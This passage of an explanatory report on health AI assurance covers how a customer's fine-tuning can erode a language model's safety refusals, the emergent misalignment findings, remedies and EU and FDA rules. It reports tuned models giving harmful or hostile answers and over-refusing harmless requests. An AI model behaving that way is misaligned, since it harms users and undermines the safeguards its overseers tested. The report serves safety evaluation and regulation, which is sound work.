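Shared testing is the obvious solution. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024) notes that the United States has no public, nationwide mechanism for evaluating health AI objectively, and proposes a network of laboratories to provide one. In *The New Gravity*, Akbarialiabad, Grada and colleagues (2026) consider what role academic medical centres should have now that industry builds the leading models. These centres could validate models independently.

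How much this helps depends on what the laboratory tests. If it runs the vendor's standard model on its own records, that is another external validation, and it doesn't test a particular hospital's data mapping or refitted weights. The Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* suggests cheap periodic retests on existing test data, but these have the same problem. To assess a local version, the laboratory has to run that version on data from that hospital's recent patients.

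Large networks such as Mass General Brigham, whose central team did the testing for its rural hospitals, already do something like this. An independent hospital would have to buy the same service. If vendors paid for it instead, the laboratory would depend on income from the companies whose products it judged. Either way, the hospital would still be responsible for acting on the laboratory's evidence.

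A testing service would also need pass marks, and nobody has agreed on any. States had already passed 33 laws on AI in healthcare by the end of July 2026, Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, and some are setting up sandboxes. According to Hughes (2026), in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, sees a lack of proof that tools work as a bigger obstacle than policy. In Tanner's report, Anderson asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, and said that "we don’t know the answer". Accuracy would be a poor measure anyway, because where sepsis is rare, even an alert that never fired would score well.

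## Do a language model's safeguards survive a customer's fine-tuning?

A sepsis alert performs one task, so a hospital that retrains it knows what to test. A general-purpose language model will attempt almost any request, but its developer has trained it to refuse some, such as a request for help poisoning a relative. If a hospital fine-tunes the model to write better letters, the letters may improve while the refusals weaken, and staff who check only the letters won't notice.

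Suppose the hypothetical hospital licenses a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. Staff can write standing instructions, such as "keep replies short and never change a dose", which the software puts in front of every message. They can add retrieval, in which the software searches the hospital's own documents and gives the model the passages relevant to each message. Or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on, say, 5,000 old messages and the replies nurses sent.

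Only fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers inside the model that the developer tested. Bad instructions or an outdated leaflet can still lead to a dangerous reply, so the hospital has to test those changes too. But after fine-tuning, the developer's results describe a model the hospital no longer runs, just as a vendor's figures do after a hospital refits a sepsis alert. Many developers also run separate filters that check requests and replies. Fine-tuning doesn't change those filters, but a firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers has only the filters it installs.

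Many customers train only a small add-on. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each table of weights W and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

new weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At a "rank" of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so the hospital trains only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. But their product BA can change all 16.8 million entries of W, and the model uses those entries for every request, whether or not the request comes from a patient.

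### Why a narrow update can have wide effects

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the replies in the training examples more probable. It doesn't measure the effect on the model's other behaviour. If none of the 5,000 messages contains a request that a nurse refused, a version that no longer refuses such requests can score as well as one that still does.

Fine-tuning would do little harm to safeguards if each skill had its own weights, but skills share them. In a hypothetical model, the log-odds of refusing are 3 for a harmful request and −5 for an ordinary one. Every fine-tuning example shows a helpful reply, so training lowers the log-odds by 2 for all requests, much as an intercept update moves every patient's score by the same amount.

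| | Refused before tuning | Refused after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests | 95% | 73% |

The hospital's model would needlessly refuse slightly fewer requests, which staff would probably welcome. But the share of harmful requests it answers would rise from 5% to 27%. Real models have no single number for refusal, so the effects are less uniform than in this example.

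In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of sharing inside real models. They recorded activations, the intermediate values a network computes as it processes a prompt, before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with those on the evaluation prompts, so training on one subject had also altered how the model handled others.

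### The early findings

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that a customer can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and tested each model on 330 harmful requests before and after. The share of requests that received clearly harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Training on openly harmful examples weakened refusals more, but a firm can avoid using such examples.

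In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The tuned model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on a few questions the team had selected, and less often on a broader set. The original model never gave such answers to the selected questions.

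Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same. So whether bad behaviour spreads beyond the training task seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. Few firms would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but a bank might train one on old sales conversations in which staff pushed unsuitable products, without thinking of them as relevant to safety.

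### Newer results, mostly from medicine

The best recent comparisons test a specialised model against the general model it was built from. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) did this with a Japanese-language medical safety test that uses three-turn conversations designed to elicit unsafe answers. Higher scores mean safer answers. The paper compared general models from the Qwen3 family with medical versions from the II-Medical family.

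The general model with 8 billion weights scored 5.60 and its medical version scored 4.50, a drop of about a fifth. The general model with 32 billion weights scored 6.40, and its medical version dropped by more than 1.10 points, to below 5.30. The large medical model therefore did worse on this test than the small general one, so a hospital that bought the larger model for safety and then tuned it this way could have lost more safety than it gained.

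That evidence covers two pairs of models from one family, and a specialist medical model has probably had far more extra training than a hospital could provide with 5,000 messages. *JMedEthicBench* also found that many commercial models scored among the highest and held up well over all three turns, but it tested them as supplied, so their scores don't show how they would perform after a customer's fine-tuning.

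*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) covers more model families and has less uniform results. The researchers compared medically tuned models that might control a robot attending to patients with their general counterparts. Overall, medical tuning brought no significant safety benefit. UltraMedical became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. For MedGemma, the effect depended on the model's size.

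The researchers suggest that training on clinical questions rewards a model for complying, which may weaken its refusals. UltraMedical is a counterexample, which suggests that medical tuning need not have this effect. But a buyer can't tell from the word "medical" which kind of model it is getting, and an average across all the families wouldn't help a hospital that had chosen one of the three that got worse.

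There is less evidence about ordinary business uses. In 2024 Robust Intelligence, a company that sold AI security products, tested versions of Llama 2 tuned for finance, law and biomedicine, and reported that they were more than 22 times as likely as the original to give a harmful response. The direction of this result agrees with the medical results. But the company had a commercial interest in finding risks, the model is now old, and a ratio like that can look alarming when the original almost never fails (a rise from 0.5% to 11% would produce it). Tests of current models on the tasks most firms use them for, such as answering customers or sorting invoices, would be much more informative.

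How much fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards seems to depend heavily on the task. In a 2024 follow-up, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi's team tuned Llama 2 on several harmless tasks. Training it to summarise chat conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from about 2% to about 23%, while training it to solve school maths problems raised the rate only to about 3%. Tuning a model on invoices might therefore barely weaken its safeguards, but a firm would have to test the model to find out.

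### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Since the training data contain no refusals, an obvious remedy is to add some. Federico Bianchi and colleagues reported in 2023 that adding a few hundred safety examples, 3% of the training set, made a tuned Llama model substantially safer. With too many, the model began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. That matters in a hospital, where a parent who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler needs an answer. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that mixing in safety examples helped but did not fully restore the model's original safety.

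Training on good examples afterwards may work less well. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that handles images and text and had picked up bad behaviour from narrow training. The researchers then trained it further on harmless examples. Shown the same picture, the damaged model invented a skydiving scene, and the repaired one gave a judgmental, stereotyped description. The misalignment score fell from 95 for the first answer to 55 for the second. This is one example, not an average, but the researchers also concluded that the repair was partial overall.

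Another remedy is to limit how much fine-tuning can change the model. Qi's team argued in 2024 that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, because a model that starts by declining usually continues to decline. They penalised changes to those opening words during fine-tuning. This cut the harmful-answer rate after the chat-summary training from 23% to about 3%, and the model still learned to summarise almost as well. That is the largest benefit of any remedy here, though it was measured on an old and fairly small model.

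A cruder limit did not work. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule, which controls how quickly the weights change during training, looking for a version that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong examples. The two results don't really conflict, because one team was protecting refusals during harmless training, while the other was training on a task that itself caused misbehaviour. But they suggest that a limit has to protect something specific, and that training more gently is not enough.

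Screening the training data for harmful content is the easiest remedy to automate, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity detectors have nothing to find in harmless examples, and earlier studies severely degraded a model's safety with only 100 of those. In one of these studies, Luxi He and colleagues (2024) chose the 100 examples for their effect, and random ones did far less damage, so an ordinary customer should not expect such a severe result. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* proposes rating each example by its effect on the model's weights, which makes more sense than rating its wording.

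Some researchers intervene while the tuned model is running instead of changing its weights. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes the tuned model's scores for each possible next word with those of a safer model. This suits firms that have already paid for a specialised model and don't want to train it again. However, they have to run and maintain a second model. The team tested the method only in English and only with automated grading.

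Even with these remedies, a hospital still needs to retest its tuned model, because they work on average and may fail on the one version it runs. Retesting a language model takes far less time than retesting a sepsis alert. A hospital may need 17,000 encounters to find 500 septic patients, but it can write harmful test requests at any time and send the same ones to the original and tuned models in an afternoon. If the tuned model gives no harmful answer to 300 of them, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below 1% for requests of that kind.

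A safety test covers only the subjects its testers choose, which is a serious limit because narrow training does uneven damage that may lie in a subject they left out. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's activations before tuning could help predict which prompts it would handle badly afterwards. This might help testers choose their questions, if they have access to those activations. The test should also include conversations of several turns, as *JMedEthicBench* does, and some harmless requests that sound harmful.

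A good safety result for one fine-tuned version of a model may not hold for the next. Kathleen Fraser and colleagues found in 2025 that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety results. A firm that retrains its model each month using the same procedure therefore can't rely on the previous month's safety test.

### The EU's one-third rule

Most customers who fine-tune a model will not become its provider under European law. Under separate rules in the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have duties such as documentation. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on the scope of those duties, including when they pass to a firm that modifies someone else's model.

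A firm becomes a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the potential for harm on a very large scale). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the firm doesn't know that amount and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

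For a given model, the computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a customer that tunes all the weights would reach the threshold at about 5 trillion tokens. The hospital's 5,000 messages and replies, at 400 tokens each and with three passes through the data, come to 6 million tokens. The hospital would need more than 800,000 times as much text to become the provider.

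The amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether the safeguards have survived. The clearest evidence is Betley's experiment, where nearly identical training produced broad misbehaviour or none, depending on whether the user in the training examples had asked for the insecure code. In the 2024 study, training on maths and training on chat summaries also had very different effects, though neither used close to a third of the computing that went into the original model. A computing threshold low enough to cover the harmful cases would also cover almost every customer's fine-tuning.

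The rule makes more sense as a test of who has built a new model. A firm would give a model substantial new abilities through large amounts of extra training, and a numerical threshold lets thousands of small businesses tell whether they are AI developers without asking a lawyer. The rule may also be less rigid than it looks. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), what counts as a significant change depends on the case, and the one-third figure is a general presumption. A regulator could perhaps argue that a cheap modification had raised systemic risk by removing a powerful model's refusals.

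Even when a firm crosses the threshold, its duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). This limit is reasonable for paperwork, since the firm can't document training it never saw, but it works poorly for safeguards because the damage from fine-tuning appears in behaviour the firm never set out to modify.

Orrick also explains that the threshold applies only to downstream firms. If the original provider fine-tunes the model, or someone does so on its behalf, the result is still the same model and the provider keeps its duties. Neither case clearly covers the common arrangement in which the customer supplies the examples and starts the training, which then runs on the developer's computers.

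The AI Act's high-risk rules apply regardless of how much computing the fine-tuning used, so they may still require an assessment if a firm builds its tuned model into hiring software or a medical device. A shop's customer-service assistant would usually fall under neither these rules nor the duties that depend on computing, so nobody would have to check whether it still refused the requests that the original model did.

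### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA starts with the finished product. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away, noting that the FDA published its first discussion paper on changes to AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance only years later.

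Under the paper's approach, the manufacturer would have to evaluate the device as patients and doctors will use it, not just the underlying model. The evidence required would depend on what the device does and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. Advice on poison ivy would need less evidence than advice on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain.

A manufacturer could catch much of the damage that fine-tuning can do by repeating its original tests after a change and comparing the results. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten things that a manufacturer might have to test, including whether the device stays within its scope when users try to push it outside, recognises emergencies and expresses uncertainty. Needless refusals would also count as failures. A model fine-tuned to write warmer replies should fail if it no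 longer stays within its scope.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the paper also covers changes to prompts, retrieval and guardrails. So a change to instructions or retrieval could require a new test of the device, even though it leaves the developer's weights intact. Manufacturers might describe some changes beforehand in a predetermined change control plan, but the FDA recognises that changes to generative AI are hard to specify fully in advance. Fine-tuning on new examples with a fixed procedure is probably one of the easier changes to specify.

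A device maker usually knows little about how someone else trained the model it is building on. The FDA therefore suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including known failures, safety guardrails and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file without seeing it. The file would help reviewers judge the original model, but a description of that model's guardrails is weak evidence about a device whose maker has since fine-tuned the model. Developers also have little incentive to disclose anything, as the FDA acknowledges in its question on the subject.

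Stakeholders gave the FDA competing views on its approach, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight, while the provider groups in Vaidya's report wanted developers held responsible.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports sorting devices by risk but objects to testing them for general "competency". It prefers tests of a device's intended tasks, because a broad test might imply that the device has human-like abilities. Task-specific tests are easier to design and to grade as pass or fail. They are also the most likely to miss what fine-tuning breaks, since the tuned task is the one thing that has probably improved. A manufacturer could address most of the Chamber's concern by testing the intended tasks in depth and adding a fixed set of requests that the device should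 decline.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version at one moment. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful, noting that the FDA has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also objects that the paper skips the earlier question of how a manufacturer should write the requirements that its pass marks will be based on.

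Lenz also points to a gap in the current rules. Manufacturers must recheck a released device when they change its design, but a generative device may drift without any distinct change. The developer of the underlying model may also alter it, and Innolitics recommends that manufacturers negotiate for a fixed version and for notice of changes. Once the developer stops offering that version, the manufacturer has to fine-tune a new model on the old examples and test the result from the beginning.
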